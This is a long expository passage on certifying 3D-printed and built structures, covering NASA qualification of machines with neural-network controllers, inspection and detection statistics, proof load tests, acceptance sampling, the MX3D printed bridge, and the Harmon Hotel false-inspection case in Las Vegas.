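The rules so far define a process by its settings, but a controller that changes the laser power during a build follows a rule for choosing them. NASA's standard does not cover machines that change their settings during a build in response to sensors, and its qualification method also excludes software that varies settings based on a prediction of how the build will go. The exclusion applies to simple feedback as well as learned software, because either would require qualifying the adaptive algorithm too. A maker can seek approval for an exception but must then establish the quality and material performance of each part individually.

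Learned software does not cause this difficulty if a maker uses it only before qualification. NASA does not prescribe how to find good settings, so a neural network could propose them. The maker would then lock the settings and test them as if an engineer had chosen them.

**A frozen model.** A neural network turns sensor readings into commands using its weights, a large set of numbers learned in training. If the weights stay the same, the rule for choosing commands is fixed, and the maker can identify it by a file hash. The commands still vary with the readings. Suppose the network may choose any laser power from 270 to 330 watts. Tests at constant powers across that range could all produce sound metal, but they would not show what happens when the power swings between the two ends several times in a layer.

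The trials therefore need to include shapes that are difficult for the controller to handle, such as thin walls next to thick blocks. The network should act only on sensor readings within the range covered by the trials, and a separate, simpler program should stop the build if a reading falls outside it.

A frozen model can go wrong because its sensor changes. If soot on a window makes the melt pool look dimmer than it is, a printer with fixed settings still makes a sound part, although its record is wrong. A controller using that reading would raise the power until the reading looked normal, so the part would overheat while the log showed no problem. The evidence for certification should therefore include data from a second sensor that the controller does not use.

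Under NASA's equipment rules, a software update ends a machine's active qualification, but retesting one of its qualified processes is enough to restore them all. That retest is weak evidence if the maker has retrained the machine's model between builds, because the model's behaviour may have changed in situations that the test build does not contain.

As an inexpensive extra check, the maker can feed recordings from past builds to the old and new networks and compare their commands. The maker can then print and test the cases where the commands differ, which fits the FAA's demand for "testing of differences" after a change. Recordings cannot replace a physical build, because a different command would have changed the melt pool and every reading after it. If several printers each retrain on their own data, the maker has to qualify each printer's process separately.

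If the network controlling the machine learns during the build, the version that controls the melting of the last layer differs from the one used for the first, and the maker may have tested neither. Read literally, the rule on software updates would end the machine's qualification in the middle of the job. Coupons also become much less useful, because NASA's use of them assumes a process that has reached a steady state. The maker could prove that the network's commands will always stay within certain limits, but that would not prove that every sequence of commands makes good metal. Most of the evidence would have to come from the finished part. It would be easier to let the network learn from recorded data, keep the new weights out of use until the build ends, and then treat them as a software update.

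The table applies this reasoning to particular changes. The test is whether a change could alter the commands, or their effect on the metal, beyond what the trials covered.

| Change | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Any new weights | Comparison on recordings and a test build, with full requalification if the commands differ widely |
| Wider limits on commands | Full requalification, with specimens at the new extremes |
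| New part shape, same weights | A trial part, and requalification if sensor readings leave the tested range |
| New or repositioned control sensor | Recalibration and a test build |
| Different computer, same weights | A timing check and a test build |
| New software that only stores logs | Proof that it cannot affect the controller, and an entry in the machine's log |

Changing the computer matters because the laser moves quickly. At one metre per second, a command that arrives a millisecond late takes effect a millimetre too far along. The table is more lenient about the logging software than NASA's general rule, which covers all software updates. However, the producer, the responsible engineers and the NASA customer can agree in writing to adjust the retesting.

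None of these responses helps if nobody knows which version of the network ran, so the maker should record the hash of the weights with every build. Otherwise, a certifier may later find that the printer and the network are both qualified but be unable to connect either qualification to the part.

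## What inspection and load tests of a finished object can show

If nobody can connect a part to a qualified process, an inspector can still look for flaws inside it, and an engineer can load it to see whether it holds. Both tests give useful evidence, but a pass means less when nobody knows how the part was made.

### What each method detects and misses

In ultrasonic testing, a probe sends short pulses of sound into the metal and picks up the echoes. Sound reflects strongly where metal meets air, so a crack or a patch of unfused metal shows up well if the pulse strikes it squarely, even deep inside a thick part. A crack that lies along the path of the sound reflects little. Leskelä's *Improvement of ultrasonic testing of dissimilar metal welds* lists other difficulties, including complicated shapes, tight branching cracks, and large grains in the metal, which scatter the sound and create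 noise that can hide a small echo.

Pores show up well in an X-ray image because there is less metal in the beam's path. A crack removes hardly any metal, so it shows up only if the beam runs along it. According to Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, turning a very tight crack by a few degrees can change it from easily visible to undetectable. A shallow crack that is easy to see in thin metal can also be invisible in thick metal. Cracks on the uneven top of a weld were harder to see than cracks at its root, because the uneven surface helped hide them. The ridged surface of a printed part probably makes cracks harder to see in the same way.

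In a dye penetrant test, an inspector spreads a coloured or fluorescent liquid over the part, wipes it off, and applies a powder that draws the remaining liquid back out of any cracks. The method covers large, awkward surfaces cheaply but reveals only flaws that are open to the surface. Machining can smear metal across a crack and seal it. People who make practice specimens sometimes load them again to reopen such cracks. The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009) calls this controversial because it can make cracks in the specimens easier to find than real ones.

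Eddy current testing uses a coil carrying alternating current to create small circulating currents in nearby metal. A crack disturbs these currents, and the instrument detects the change. The method can find fine cracks, but only at or just below the surface and only in materials that conduct electricity. Detection also depends on the crack's orientation. In an early set of trials for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), eddy current testing from the cracked side had the highest detection rate on welds between different metals, but no method in those trials measured the cracks' depth accurately.

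X-ray tomography shows internal cavities and blocked channels in three dimensions, which makes it valuable for printed parts. Its resolution gets coarser as the part gets larger. If a detector 2,000 pixels wide has to cover a part 200 millimetres across, each pixel covers a tenth of a millimetre, and a crack a hundredth of a millimetre wide may not show up. Thick, dense metal also absorbs too much of the beam.

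None of these methods reliably finds a "kissing bond", in which two surfaces touch but barely stick together. A film of grease under an adhesive can cause one. Sound crosses the contact almost as if the bond were good, X-rays show no missing material, and dye has no opening to enter. The FAA's former rule for small composite aircraft, 14 CFR 23.573, therefore gave makers three options for a bonded joint whose failure would destroy the aircraft: design the structure so that a failed area could not spread too far, load-test every joint they produced, or use an inspection method that reliably established each joint's strength. Engineers still have no general method that meets the third option.

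### How large a flaw can inspectors miss?

A probability-of-detection curve shows how the chance of finding a flaw rises with its size. The Department of Defense handbook, which engineers know as MIL-HDBK-1823A, is the usual guide, and ASTM's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023) still refers to it. To produce a curve, a test team gives inspectors specimens with flaws of known sizes, along with sound ones, and records what they find. A statistician then fits a formula to the results, for example

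POD(*a*) = Φ((*a* − μ) / σ)

Here *a* is the size of the flaw, μ is the size at which inspectors find a flaw half the time, σ describes how gradually the curve rises, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The size at which the curve reaches 90 per cent is called *a*₉₀. A trial with a limited number of flaws may underestimate it, so engineers use a more cautious figure, *a*₉₀/₉₅. If the trial were repeated many times, their method would give a figure above the true *a*₉₀ 95 per cent of the time. The Department of Defense stresses that the purpose is to learn the size of the largest crack an inspection can miss, which may be much larger than the smallest it has found. For trials that record only hits and misses, the handbook recommends at least 60 places with flaws and three times as many without. The inspectors should come from the whole eligible workforce, because testing only the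 best one would overstate how well the others detect flaws.

Engineers have a shortcut for testing an inspector on flaws of a single size. If the inspector finds 29 out of 29, this shows with 95 per cent confidence that the inspector's true chance of finding such a flaw is above 90 per cent. An inspector whose true chance was 90 per cent or lower would get a perfect score less than 5 per cent of the time, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. Twenty-eight flaws are too few, since 0.9²⁸ is about 0.052. If the plan allows one miss, the inspector has to find 45 out of 46.

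An inspector who finds 95 per cent of such flaws has only a 23 per cent chance of passing the shortcut test, which requires finding all of 29 different flaws. The handbook compares repeated looks at one flaw to five people examining one apple from a barrel. Even if all five agree that it is red, they know no more about the colour of the other apples than the first person did.

### Blind trials of weld inspectors

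Xia and colleagues gave five inspectors simulated X-ray images of a weld containing 105 cracks. Each image had zero to three cracks, and each inspector viewed the whole set twice, about a week apart. The inspectors found half of the cracks that were about 33 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) deep. The depth needed for detection varied more between cracks (standard deviation about 15 microns) than between inspectors (about 4 microns).

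From these figures, *a*₉₀ comes to roughly 53 microns. It would have been less than one micron lower if every inspector had been exactly average, because most of the variation came from the cracks' width, angle and position. Individual skill still mattered, and two inspectors differed by about 6 microns. Display settings also mattered. In early sessions, inspectors could adjust how the image's grey levels appeared, and they missed far more cracks. The researchers discarded those results and repeated the trial with controlled settings. All the simulated cracks were open, so the figures are probably too favourable for cracks that stress holds shut.

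*Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues, 2019) compared three experienced inspectors with a neural network on 200 ultrasonic images of a steel pipe weld, 86 of which contained cracks. The inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of detecting cracks of 3.0, 2.7 and 5.6 millimetres, and raised 36, 917 and 2 false alarms respectively. The second inspector, who could detect the smallest cracks of the three, therefore marked more than four uncracked places per image on average. The network found every crack, including the smallest at 0.9 millimetres, and raised no false alarms.

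Software had created all the cracked images behind that remarkable score, for both training and testing, by altering the echoes of just three real cracks. Virkkunen and colleagues did not expect the network to work unchanged on cracks in general. A certifier would have the same reason to doubt the network if a new process produced a kind of flaw it had not been trained on.

Trials on physical specimens also give uneven results. In *Results of Blind Testing* (Meyer and Heasler, 2017), 14 commercial teams carried out 71 inspections of nickel-alloy test pieces with 23 procedures. The surfaces were close to ideal, yet procedures using similar ultrasonic techniques performed very differently. On the smaller pipe welds, only two of nine procedures measured crack depth with the accuracy intended in the American code. An average curve can hide such differences. *Guidance for Performing Probability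 of Detection Analysis for Nuclear Power Component Inspections* (Meyer and Holmes, 2022) warns that the confidence limits around an average show how well the trial measured that average, not how far the worst teams fall below it.

### What a pass means

Suppose an inspection detects 90 per cent of critical flaws and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound parts. The table shows the results for 10,000 parts from a good, well-known process that makes 2 per cent bad parts, and for 10,000 from an unknown process that happens to make 30 per cent.

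| | Known process | Unknown process |
|---|---|---|
| Parts with a critical flaw | 200 | 3,000 |
| Flawed parts that pass | 20 | 300 |
| Sound parts that pass | 9,310 | 6,650 |
| Chance that a passed part is flawed | 0.2% | 4.3% |

The same inspector, with the same equipment, gives both groups the same pass, but a passed part from the unknown process is about 20 times as likely to have a critical flaw. In general, if a share *p* of parts is flawed, the inspection detects a share *D* of those, and it wrongly rejects a share *F* of sound parts, then

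chance of a flaw after a pass = *p*(1 − *D*) / [*p*(1 − *D*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*)]

*D* and *F* come from trials of the inspection, but *p* comes from knowledge of the process. A certifier who knows nothing about the process has no sound basis for *p*, and so can't say how much confidence a pass justifies.

An unknown process can also lower *D*. The 90 per cent figure comes from a trial with particular flaws. Xia and colleagues argue that knowing which flaws a part may contain is as important as knowing how inspectors vary. If the unknown process makes tighter cracks or cracks at a different angle, the inspection might detect only 60 per cent of them. The chance that a passed part is flawed then rises from 4.3 to about 15 per cent.

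Inspecting each part a second time is a better use of money if the second method relies on different physics, such as ultrasound after X-rays. If two X-ray inspections were independent, the chance that a part that passed still has a flaw would fall from 4.3 per cent after one inspection to about 0.5 per cent after two. But they are not independent, because a crack at the wrong angle to the beam is still at the wrong angle the second time.

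In a large batch, the rejection rate gives some information about the process. In the example, the inspector would reject about 7 per cent of parts from the known process and 31 per cent from the unknown one. A certifier who saw 31 rejections in 100 parts would have good reason to distrust the other 69. A certifier of a single house or bridge has no rejection rate to use.

### Assuming that the inspector missed a crack

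Aircraft engineers have a way to live with imperfect inspection, called damage tolerance. They assume that the part already contains the largest crack that inspectors could have missed, in the worst place. They then calculate how many loads the part can take before this crack grows long enough to break it. For many steels, a crack of length *a* grows in each cycle of loading by roughly

*C* × (Δσ × √(π*a*))³

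where Δσ is the range of stress in the cycle and *C* is a constant that engineers measure on samples of the metal.

Suppose the stress in a steel part cycles between zero and 150 megapascals, and the part breaks when a crack reaches 51 millimetres. With a typical *C* for structural steel (6.9 × 10⁻¹², in metres and megapascals), a 2-millimetre crack takes about 277,000 cycles to reach that length. If inspectors could have missed a 4-millimetre crack, the calculated life falls to about 176,000 cycles. Engineers divide the calculated life by a safety factor. Scheduling the next inspection at half that life, for example, gives inspectors another chance to find the crack after it has grown.

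In practice, the assumed crack is usually *a*₉₀/₉₅, but inspectors can miss cracks of that size and occasionally longer ones. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* compares this chance of a miss with the FAA's target for commercial aircraft of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A single inspection that finds nine flaws in ten reduces the risk only by a factor of ten, so design and manufacturing have to provide the rest of the reduction.

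The calculation also depends on the toughness of the metal, which a bad process can ruin without leaving a visible flaw. The critical crack length is proportional to the square of the toughness. If the toughness in the example is half what the engineer assumed, the life falls from 277,000 to about 208,000 cycles, which a safety factor of two would cover. If the toughness is a fifth of the assumed value, a 2-millimetre crack is already almost critical, and the part lasts about 3,000 cycles. For a part from an unobserved process, someone therefore has to test the metal itself, using either a coupon known to come from the same run or a piece cut from the part.

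### Loading the object to see if it holds

In a proof test, engineers apply a load at least as large as the object should carry in service, and usually larger. If the object survives, it was strong enough for that load at the time of the test. This is powerful evidence about an unobserved process because the engineers don't have to know what might have gone wrong. For example, a load that pulls on a kissing bond, where two surfaces touch but barely adhere, can break it even though no instrument would have found it.

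A proof test also shows how long any hidden crack could be. Under the simple theory behind the calculation above, the critical crack length is inversely proportional to the square of the stress. If a part survives twice its working stress, any crack in it must grow to at least four times its present length before the working stress can break the part. This holds for any toughness, provided the metal does not become more brittle later, for instance in cold weather. But the test load can itself lengthen a crack, so engineers watch for permanent bending as well as collapse.

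A load test has to apply force in a direction that stresses the suspected weakness. A sideways push would test the weak joint in the imaginary printed wall, but heavy weights on top would not.

Even a well-chosen proof test provides little evidence of how an object will withstand fatigue, corrosion or fire. A bracket may hold twice its working load once and still crack after a million small vibrations. Concrete protects the steel bars inside it from moisture and heat, but a wall whose concrete is too thin over the bars can pass a load test as easily as a sound wall. The defect may become apparent only after the bars have rusted for years or the wall has been exposed to fire for half an hour.

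### The robot-printed bridge in Amsterdam

The Dutch company MX3D used welding robots to build a stainless-steel footbridge in layers. According to the University of Twente's *World premiere Queen Maxima opens first 3D printed steel bridge*, it is 12.2 metres long and weighs 6,000 kilograms. Ingenia's *3D printing a bridge with a twin* reports that four robots printed it in six months, and that its material and design fell outside the normal codes for bridges. The engineers could not rely on those codes, so they had to collect their own evidence.

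*Testing and initial verification of the world's first metal 3D printed bridge* describes how Gardner, Kyvelou and colleagues tested the bridge. They measured the printed shapes, tested the material, and compressed short sections of the structure. They also modelled the bridge on a computer and loaded the real one at several stages during and after construction. The small samples showed how the metal behaves up to the point of failure, without the need to load the bridge itself that far. The full-scale tests checked for problems that the samples or the model might have missed, such as a bad joint between two printed sections.

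Published accounts disagree about how severe the bridge's final load test was. Ingenia says the load was 20 tonnes, the maximum design load. Innovation Toronto's *The world's first 3D printed steel bridge*, a reposted university announcement, says it was at least 19.5 tons, well above the "ultimate design load". If Ingenia is right, the test showed that the bridge could carry its full design load but did not demonstrate any reserve beyond it. Ingenia's account is safer to rely on because it does not assume that the bridge was tested beyond its design load.

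The bridge opened in July 2021 with a network of sensors that researchers planned to use to monitor its condition under pedestrian traffic, according to Brogan in *World’s first 3D-printed steel footbridge unveiled by Queen Máxima in Amsterdam*. Monitoring makes sense because the load test could not show how the printed steel would age. If the robots had worked unobserved, the full-scale test would have been just as informative, but nobody could have assumed that the small samples matched the bridge.

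### When someone doubts a concrete building

ACI 318, the American Concrete Institute's code for concrete structures, has a chapter on existing buildings whose strength is in doubt. If engineers understand the weakness well and can measure the dimensions and materials, they may assess the strength by calculation. Otherwise the code calls for a load test. The figures below come from the 2014 edition, and later editions changed some details.

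For an ordinary floor, the total load during the test must be at least 1.15 times the dead load (the weight of the structure and its permanent fittings) plus 1.5 times the live load (people and furniture). If the dead load is 6 kilopascals and the live load is 3, the total is 11.4 kilopascals, which is 27 per cent more than the floor should carry in normal use. The floor already supports its dead load, so the crew adds 5.4 kilopascals, equivalent to about 55 centimetres of water. They add it in at least four steps, leave it in place for 24 hours, remove it, and measure the floor again a day later.

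A concrete floor fails a load test if the compressed concrete crushes or breaks away. It must also either bend very little under the load or spring back when the load is removed. The limit on bending is the square of the span divided by 20,000 times the thickness, which is 9 millimetres for a floor that is 200 millimetres thick and spans 6 metres. This floor can sink by 12 millimetres and still pass if it recovers at least 9 millimetres, or three quarters, of that. If a floor stays bent, its steel bars may have stretched permanently or slipped in the concrete.

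If the doubt is about deterioration, a building that passes may stay in use only for a limited time, with further checks. The code's commentary says the chapter is not a way to approve new construction methods. The chapter's test loads also exclude wind and earthquakes, so an engineer with doubts about the printed wall would have to design a separate test that loads it sideways.

An engineer who relies on calculation must measure the position and thickness of the steel bars. The code accepts drawings in place of a full survey if checks at representative places confirm them. An unwatched printer's design file is a drawing of this kind, so the engineer would first have to compare it with the steel actually in the wall.

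## What testing a sample can show about the rest

Checking the steel inside a concrete wall against a drawing requires breaking the concrete open, which nobody can do to every wall of a building that people will use. Inspectors therefore test some items and draw a conclusion about the others. Whether the conclusion holds depends on how they chose the items to test. In a lawsuit about a hotel tower in Las Vegas, well over $100 million depended on that question.

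### Accepting or rejecting a lot

Acceptance sampling means testing part of a delivery to decide whether to accept all of it. The delivery is the *lot*, and the *plan* sets in advance how many items the inspector will test and how many of those may fail. Suppose a builder buys 5,000 steel brackets under a plan to test 80 and accept the lot if no more than two are defective.

This plan will sometimes reject a good lot because the sample happens to include too many of its few bad brackets. The chance of that is the *producer's risk*. The *consumer's risk* is the chance of accepting a bad lot. Buyer and seller have to agree on what counts as good and bad before they can calculate either risk. If a good lot has 1 per cent defective brackets and a bad lot has 8 per cent, the producer's risk is about 5 per cent and the consumer's risk is about 4 per cent. A lot with 3 per cent defective brackets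 lies between the two, and the plan accepts it 57 per cent of the time. Only a larger sample can separate good lots from bad ones more sharply.

### When no item fails

Buyers of safety parts often allow no failures at all, which makes the mathematics simple. If a share *p* of the lot is defective, a randomly drawn item is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such items are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest defect rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, set this probability to 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

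*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If 300 randomly chosen items contain no defects, the defect rate is below 0.99 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The rule of three approximates this limit, *p*, as 3/*n* for a sample of *n* items, which gives 1 per cent here. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is roughly −*p*. By the same formula, an inspector has to find 29 flaws out of 29, and a sterility test would need three million syringes.

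As with any passed inspection, the chance that this particular lot is good also depends on how the maker's process usually performs.

A plan that allows no failures can reject lots from good makers. If one bracket in 1,000 is defective, a sample of 300 has a 26 per cent chance of containing a bad one, and the buyer then sends back a lot whose defect rate is one-tenth of the permitted limit.

Sampling is also a poor way to find a single defect. The imaginary printed wall has 119 joints, one of them weak. An inspector who cut pieces from 20 random joints would have a 17 per cent chance of hitting the weak one. To raise the chance to 95 per cent, the inspector would have to cut into 114 joints, leaving little of the wall intact.

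### What the formula assumes

The formula requires a random sample, meaning that every item in the lot has the same chance of selection. Someone usually numbers the items and picks from them with a random number generator. Inspectors who choose for themselves tend to take whatever is on top of the pallet or on the ground floor, and a maker who knows which items the inspectors will open can make those more carefully.

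The result also depends on how many defects the test detects. If it detects only 60 per cent of them, 300 passes put the upper limit on the defect rate at about 1.7 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

The third assumption is that the lot is homogeneous. A random sample lets a certifier put a limit on a lot's average defect rate even if the lot is a mixture, but that average may be a poor guide to a particular item. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 brackets, and the only defective ones are the 100 made one night when a furnace failed. The average defect rate is 1 per cent, but a customer who receives that night's brackets gets only defective ones. For the same reason, a sample of January's brackets is evidence about February's only if the process stayed the same. If nobody observed the process, a certifier can't establish that, and may not know where one lot ends and the next begins.

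### Lots made by machines

Human crews make mistakes that vary with the person, the day and the difficulty of the job. An autonomous printer's mistakes also vary to some extent, because concrete still dries out on hot days. But a software error can repeat exactly, which changes how much we can learn from a sample.

If the software leaves a steel bar out of every wall panel, opening any one panel will reveal the fault, and opening another 299 would add almost nothing. But every printer with the same software has been making the same bad panels, so a fault that is easy to find can also be very expensive.

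A fault may appear only in an unusual shape. Suppose the software misplaces the steel only where a sloping roof meets a round window, and one panel in 500 has that shape. A random sample of 60 panels has an 11 per cent chance of including one, and a sample of 300 has a 45 per cent chance. An engineer who sorts the design files by shape and opens one panel of each kind will find the fault. However, the engineer, like a software tester, has to guess which differences trigger a fault. It might depend on file size or on whether the job ran past midnight.

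Repeated faults can also make a sample much smaller than it looks. Suppose an inspector tests 300 metal brackets, all sound, but they came from only ten builds of 30. If a fault spoils either a whole build or none of it, the inspector has in effect tested ten items. The formula then allows up to 26 per cent of builds to be bad. Survey statisticians have an approximate correction for less extreme cases. With *m* items from each build, and a correlation ρ between items from the same build,

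effective sample size ≈ *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

A correlation of only 0.1 between brackets from the same build makes the 300 brackets equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and raises the upper limit on the defect rate from 1 to about 4 per cent. Taking one bracket from each of 300 builds avoids this problem without requiring more tests. A software update during production has a similar effect because it splits one lot into two, and the inspector needs to sample both.

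Repeatable faults have the advantage that, if the design file and the right version of the software survive, someone can look for them without cutting into the building. They can print the panel again and cut the copy open. The copy would reproduce a missing bar, but not a joint that dried out during a pause in printing.

### Sixty-two false reports at the Harmon Hotel

The Harmon was meant to be a 49-storey hotel and apartment tower in CityCenter, an $8.5 billion development on the Las Vegas Strip. The casino company MGM managed CityCenter and owned half of it. Perini was the main contractor, and its subcontractor Pacific Coast Steel placed the reinforcing steel. Clark County requires owners to hire approved private inspectors for complicated structural work, which is called special inspection. MGM hired Converse Consultants to do it.

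Converse's inspectors falsely recorded in 62 daily reports between March and July 2008 that the steel was in order, according to county officials cited in *Who's To Blame for Faulty Foster Tower* (Illia, 2009). On 15 floors, there were errors in the steel of the link beams, which connect sections of wall and help a tower resist earthquakes. In some places, steel hooks stuck out above the floor, and workers cut them off so they would not show. An employee of the tower's structural engineer noticed the problem while walking the site in July. By then, concrete covered much of the steel (Las Vegas Sun, 2009).

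A hearing officer for the county concluded that this was more than an honest oversight. According to the reports, the inspectors had checked the sizes, overlaps, clearances and quantities of the bars. The two inspectors had recorded problems on other floors but none on these, and the officer decided that they could not have inspected thoroughly. One of them had told the county that he had never read construction plans before this job. Converse's lawyers told the Las Vegas Sun that the officer had ignored key evidence. At the hearing, the company blamed poor communication between the many firms on site, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Lapses in talk seen to cause Harmon woes*. The county suspended Converse from taking new work for six months.

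County inspectors reviewed the daily reports and also missed the problem. If they had treated 62 clean reports as 62 clean tests, the zero-failure formula would have put the defect rate below 5 per cent. That estimate would have been invalid, even with correct arithmetic, because the reports were not tests of the steel.

### Three firms examine the tower

In January 2009, MGM cut the tower to roughly half its planned height, and in 2010 it stopped construction. Three engineering firms then examined the shell, and Illia (2011) describes their findings in *Dueling Las Vegas Hotel Engineering Reports Cloud Conflict Between Perini and MGM*. Walter P Moore, working for the county, calculated that the building would remain stable in the largest earthquake the design had to consider. Weidlinger Associates, working for MGM, found defects "so pervasive and varied" that nobody could quickly repair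 them or even determine whether repair was possible. John A. Martin & Associates, working for Perini, considered the tower safe as it stood and blamed its problems on the design.

Perini said that some of the steel could not physically fit where the drawings put it. During the lawsuit, its parent company, Tutor Perini (2012), said that a full repair would cost about $21 million, and that design errors for which MGM was responsible accounted for more than $15 million of this. MGM put the cost at about $200 million. Tutor Perini also accused MGM of wanting to get rid of 400 hotel rooms that it no longer needed after the recession. Perini's account of the drawings does not fully clear it of blame. NSPE's *Structural Integrity At Risk* (2025), an article from the US society of professional engineers that draws on CityCenter's court filings, reports that Perini's own executives admitted a breakdown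 in quality control.

The reports could disagree partly because they answered different questions. Nearly every beam in a tower can have a defect that needs repair while the tower is still strong enough to stand. But a calculation of that strength depends on what kind of steel the engineer assumes the beams are made of.

### What 397 opened elements could prove

Workers for CityCenter broke the concrete away from walls, beams and slabs to find out what steel was inside. Gary Hart, CityCenter's structural expert, evaluated 397 of these elements and found all but one defective. He then inferred that another 1,072 unopened elements were defective too. He had selected the 397 for their importance to the building under gravity, wind and earthquake loads, according to a court motion quoted in *CityCenter Appeals Order That Could Delay Demolition of the Defective 26-story Harmon* (Green, 2012).

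In July 2012, Judge Elizabeth Gonzalez ruled that CityCenter could not present this inference to a jury, because Hart had not chosen the elements at random. Perini had argued that CityCenter had skewed the tests to highlight defects. CityCenter's lawyer expected to claim at least $200 million if extrapolation were allowed, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Future of trial over CityCenter’s construction uncertain*. Without it, the company could claim only about $54 million, for the 27 per cent of elements it had opened.

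The judge's reasoning was statistically sound. By CityCenter's own figures, 396 of the 1,469 elements, or 27 per cent, were defective even if every unopened element was perfect. The sample alone could not establish a higher figure, because nobody could say how the chosen elements differed from the rest.

A much smaller random sample would have done far better. Suppose Hart had drawn 60 elements by lot and found all of them defective. If fewer than 95 per cent of the tower's elements were defective, the chance of drawing 60 defective ones would be less than 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 per cent. The sample would therefore have supported, with 95 per cent confidence, the conclusion that at least 95 per cent of the elements were defective, or about 1,396. Workers would have broken open 337 fewer elements than they did. If Hart had drawn all 397 at random and still found only one sound element, the result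 would have supported a defect rate of at least 98.8 per cent.

### Why an expert might choose the elements

Random selection has a serious weakness for judging whether a building will stand up, because it gives a minor slab the same chance as a wall that holds up half the tower. Suppose 20 of the 1,469 elements are essential in an earthquake. A random sample of 60 would miss all 20 about 43 per cent of the time. An engineer deciding whether people could safely enter the Harmon would do better to open those 20 first. If they were badly defective, the engineer could keep everyone out without knowing anything about the other 1,449.

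Hart's selection was therefore reasonable for judging safety, but CityCenter also used it to estimate defects in elements that nobody had opened. The most important elements may have had a different defect rate from the rest. According to Perini, crowded steel caused many of the errors, and heavily loaded beams tend to have the most steel, so Hart's choice may have exaggerated the defect rate. But if the crew took extra care over the important elements, the others were probably no better than the ones Hart chose.

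An expert can still argue that the same crew built the rest from the same drawings, and that the same inspectors failed to check it. This is a good reason to expect more defects, but nobody can calculate a margin of error for that expectation. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Judge’s ruling could delay implosion of Harmon Hotel* reports that the judge left room for testimony based on "engineering judgment and inferences".

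CityCenter could have combined the two methods by opening the 397 important elements and then 60 chosen at random from the other 1,072. If all 60 had been defective, it could have claimed with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of the remainder were too. The two damages figures differed by $146 million, enough to pay for extensive drilling.

### More tests, a settlement and demolition

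At the July 2012 hearing, the judge had also allowed CityCenter to demolish the tower as a business decision, on the understanding that testing was complete. Green (2012) explains in *Harmon Hotel case to be tied up in court well into 2014* that she withdrew her permission when CityCenter chose to test more elements. She also declined to say in advance whether the new method of selection would be acceptable. CityCenter meanwhile appealed her ruling on extrapolation, but the Nevada Supreme Court (2013) considered it unclear by then whether such evidence would be admissible and refused to intervene.

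By June 2013, workers had opened more than 400 further elements. John A. Martin & Associates, which had always called the tower repairable, now told the county that the testing had damaged it beyond repair. It said workers had damaged the steel and chipped away concrete behind the bars, and heavy equipment had shaken the structure. The firm urged CityCenter to prop up two walls as soon as possible in case of an earthquake, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Contractor’s consultant says testing damaged Harmon Hotel beyond repair*. Opening a sample of 60 elements would have done much less damage.

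In August, another of CityCenter's engineers reported more than 7,000 defects from this fourth phase of testing. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Judge OKs demolition of half-built CityCenter hotel tower* reported that every element workers had opened contained at least one defect needing repair. If CityCenter had chosen those elements at random, they would have been very strong evidence about the rest. The judge again approved demolition. John A. Martin & Associates still maintained that the tower posed no risk to life, according to ENR's *Court Says Long-Disputed Las Vegas Hotel Can Be Torn Down*. That is hard to reconcile with its advice in April to prop up the walls.

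An insurer then asked for time to examine the building, and the judge postponed demolition again. Crews began dismantling the tower in 2014 and finished in August 2015. The companies settled on 16 December 2014, a few hours before a trial that lawyers expected to last a year, so no jury decided whether the tower had been safe or who was to blame for the steel. According to ENR's *Substantial Payouts End Harmon Hotel Legal Battle in Las Vegas*, MGM agreed to pay Perini $153 million, while CityCenter expected about $195 million in total for its defect claims, including $85 million that insurers had already paid.

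## Inspecting building work before it is covered

Opening the Harmon Hotel's concrete to look at the steel was slow and destructive. Building codes try to avoid this by making the builder wait for approval before covering the work. *Subsection 110.1* of the Code of Massachusetts Regulations requires the permit applicant to keep any work that needs a permit "accessible and exposed" until the building official approves it. If a builder covers the work too early, the owner or contractor, not the official or the town, pays to remove or replace the covering. An inspector's approval also does not legalise work that violates the code.

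Inspections are timed so that each part of a building is checked before later work covers it. On an ordinary American house, an inspector looks at the trenches and steel before the crew pours the footings, at the buried pipes before the floor slab goes down, and at the frame and wiring before wallboard covers them. The final inspection comes just before anyone moves in, when most of the structure is out of sight.

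Some work is covered too quickly for this sequence. For block walls, F&R's *Nuances of Special Inspections* (2026), an engineering firm's checklist, calls for the inspector to check whether masons spread mortar across the required width of each block, which the next block hides within moments, and whether they finish each joint when the mortar is just firm enough to take a thumbprint. Inspecting a printed wall presents the same difficulty at every layer.

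### Hold points and special inspection

A hold point is a stage where work must stop until an inspector releases it. The exposure rule effectively creates one at each required inspection. Engineers also use a weaker arrangement, the witness point, where the builder tells the inspector when the work will happen but may continue if nobody comes. On a printer, software can enforce a hold point by locking the next step until someone enters a release code. The inspector has to control that code, because a contractor who can issue it can also skip the inspection.

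According to Structure, a magazine for structural engineers, city building inspectors in California do not have time to inspect all the work in their area. Before a concrete pour, they mostly judge whether the steel looks more or less correct.

Special inspection adds a closer check of critical work. Building codes introduced it after investigators linked several structural failures in the 1960s and 1970s to poor construction. The owner usually hires the special inspector, because an inspector paid by the contractor would have to report their own employer's mistakes. According to Structure, contractors in some places have set up their own inspection firms and hired them anyway.

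In continuous special inspection, the inspector is present throughout the work. In periodic special inspection, the inspector visits at intervals and may look at work already done. Periodic visits are enough for steel bars that stay visible until the concrete pour, but an inspector who arrives after a weld is finished cannot see its inner runs.

### Approving a method outside the code

The International Building Code (IBC) is a model code that American states and cities adopt, often with changes. Its section 104.11 lets an official approve a material or method that the code does not describe, if the applicant shows it meets the code's intent. This clause became section 104.2.3 in the 2024 edition, according to the California Division of the State Architect's *Initial Express Terms* (2024). Another clause, reproduced by the Structural Engineers Association of Georgia (SEAOG), requires special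 inspection for such alternatives.

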